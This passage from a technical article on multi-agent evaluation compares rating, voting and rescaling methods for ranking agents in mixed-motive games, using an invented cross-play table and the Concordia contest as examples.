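Marris and colleagues compared selecting policies by mean payoff with selecting them by deviation rating. They started with eight random policies per player, rated them, replaced the worst quarter with new random ones, and repeated this many times. In a zero-sum game, both methods brought the policies closer to equilibrium. In a general-sum game, only deviation rating did, but average payoffs fell by about the same amount with either method, so getting closer to equilibrium did not make the players better off.

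### Partners as voters

Voting methods need only an order of preference. In a cross-play table, each partner population can act as a voter that ranks the focal agents by what they earn with it. In the invented table, the votes are:

- Restrained partners: Greedy first, the other two tied.
- Greedy partners: Greedy and Reciprocal tied for first, Restrained last.
- Reciprocal partners: Restrained and Reciprocal tied for first, Greedy last.

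Greedy beats Restrained by two votes to one, Reciprocal beats Restrained by one vote to none, and Greedy and Reciprocal draw. The order is the same as with deviation ratings, but for a different reason. Greedy's 2-point lead with a Restrained partner counts as one vote, and so does its 4-point deficit with a Reciprocal partner.

Ignoring the size of a difference is useful when a researcher combines games with unrelated scoring scales. The researcher still has to choose among voting rules with different strengths. A Condorcet-consistent rule always picks the agent that beats every other agent head to head, if there is one. If two separate groups of voters agree on a winner, a population-consistent rule keeps that winner when the groups merge. No deterministic rule can guarantee both. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which meet both conditions by returning a probability for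 each agent. The probabilities are a Nash equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are the voting margins, so the method is close to Nash averaging with votes in place of log-odds.

Several newer methods build on this idea. In *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) learn a separate set of winners for each context, such as a prompt or a group of users. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) replaces numerical payoffs with grades and applies this to agents that play Atari games. Both treat agent evaluation as a two-player zero-sum game, so they don't address the incentives in a mixed-motive table.

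The Concordia contest shows how much a ranking can depend on the ranking rule and the pool of entries. Its organisers ranked 26 entries by several methods, then had six of the entries play one another. The table covers two entries, in2ai_megamind and taehun_cgcal. Copeland's method counts how many others an entry beats by majority vote. Ranked Pairs accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would create a cycle.

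| Ranking | in2ai_megamind | taehun_cgcal |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 entries, Elo | 1st | 4th |
| All 26 entries, Copeland | 1st | tied 2nd |
| All 26 entries, Ranked Pairs | tied 1st | 8th |
| Final six, Elo | 6th | 1st |

Some of this reordering may be noise. In the first round, the two entries were only 24 Elo points apart, which predicts a win rate of 53%. In the final, taehun_cgcal was 128 points ahead, which predicts 68%, and the voting methods also put it first. The partners had changed from characters written by the organisers to other finalists, so the entry that did best with the first group was not the best for the second.

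Which entrants are in the pool can also decide the winner when some of them cooperate as a team. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) describes a 2004 anniversary tournament with 233 entries, won by one of a group of programs that worked as a team. A ranking method that ignores exact copies may not correct for this, because teammates can play different roles.

Ignoring copies isn't always desirable either, because some kinds of partner may be more common than others in practice. Lanctot and colleagues similarly note that when a method ignores duplicate tasks, researchers can't give important tasks more weight.

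### How rescaling can reverse the order

Researchers often rescale scores before averaging them, because some partners or games allow much higher scores than others. Each column of the next table uses the same nine payoffs. The second column divides a population's mean payoff by its self-play score. The third divides each payoff by the highest that any population earned with that partner, then averages the results. The last rescales the payoffs so that the lowest with each partner is 0 and the highest is 1.

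| Population | Mean payoff | Relative to self-play | Relative to the best response | Rescaled by range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 6.00 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Greedy | 5.67 | 1.89 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Reciprocal | 6.33 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

Greedy ranks last by mean payoff, first relative to self-play, second relative to the best response, and tied for first by range. Dividing by the self-play payoff raises Greedy's score because it earns only 3 with copies of itself. This measure may suit a common-payoff game, where it shows how much of a team's score remains after a change of partner, but in a mixed-motive game an agent can improve its ratio by doing worse with copies of itself.

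Rescaling by range changes how much weight each partner gets. Payoffs with a Greedy partner run only from 2 to 3, while those with a Reciprocal partner run from 4 to 8, so one point earned with Greedy counts as much as four earned with Reciprocal. The result also depends on the weakest entrant. Adding a focal agent that earned 0 with every partner would give Reciprocal a score of 0.93 and Greedy 0.83, breaking the tie for first place.

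Limits that don't depend on the entrants avoid that problem. The Concordia organisers rescaled scores by the theoretical minimum and maximum of each scenario, whereas *Re-evaluating Evaluation* used the lowest and highest scores among the Atari agents it compared. For the best-response measure, the researcher can train a new agent against each partner, as Wang and colleagues did in Overcooked. None of these choices is neutral. The welfare-based score for bargaining games isn't either, because it depends on the ideas of fairness the researcher lists.

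### What to print beside a single number

A rating or rank can be a convenient headline if readers can also see what went into it. A report on a mixed-motive game should include:

- The full table, with the diagonal marked and error bars based on training runs. The invented means of 6.33, 6 and 5.67 are so close that an unlucky run could change their order.
- Both sides' payoffs from every match, with a second table for the partners if the game has more than two players or different roles.
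- The composition of each group, which McKee and colleagues list for every game.
- The pool, including how many runs each population contributed, how much weight each received, and any rescaling.

The researcher can also repeat the ranking with each population left out in turn, which requires no new games. Without Restrained, Reciprocal leads Greedy by 5.5 to 3.5. Without Greedy, Restrained and Reciprocal tie at 8, and without Reciprocal, Greedy leads Restrained by 6.5 to 5.
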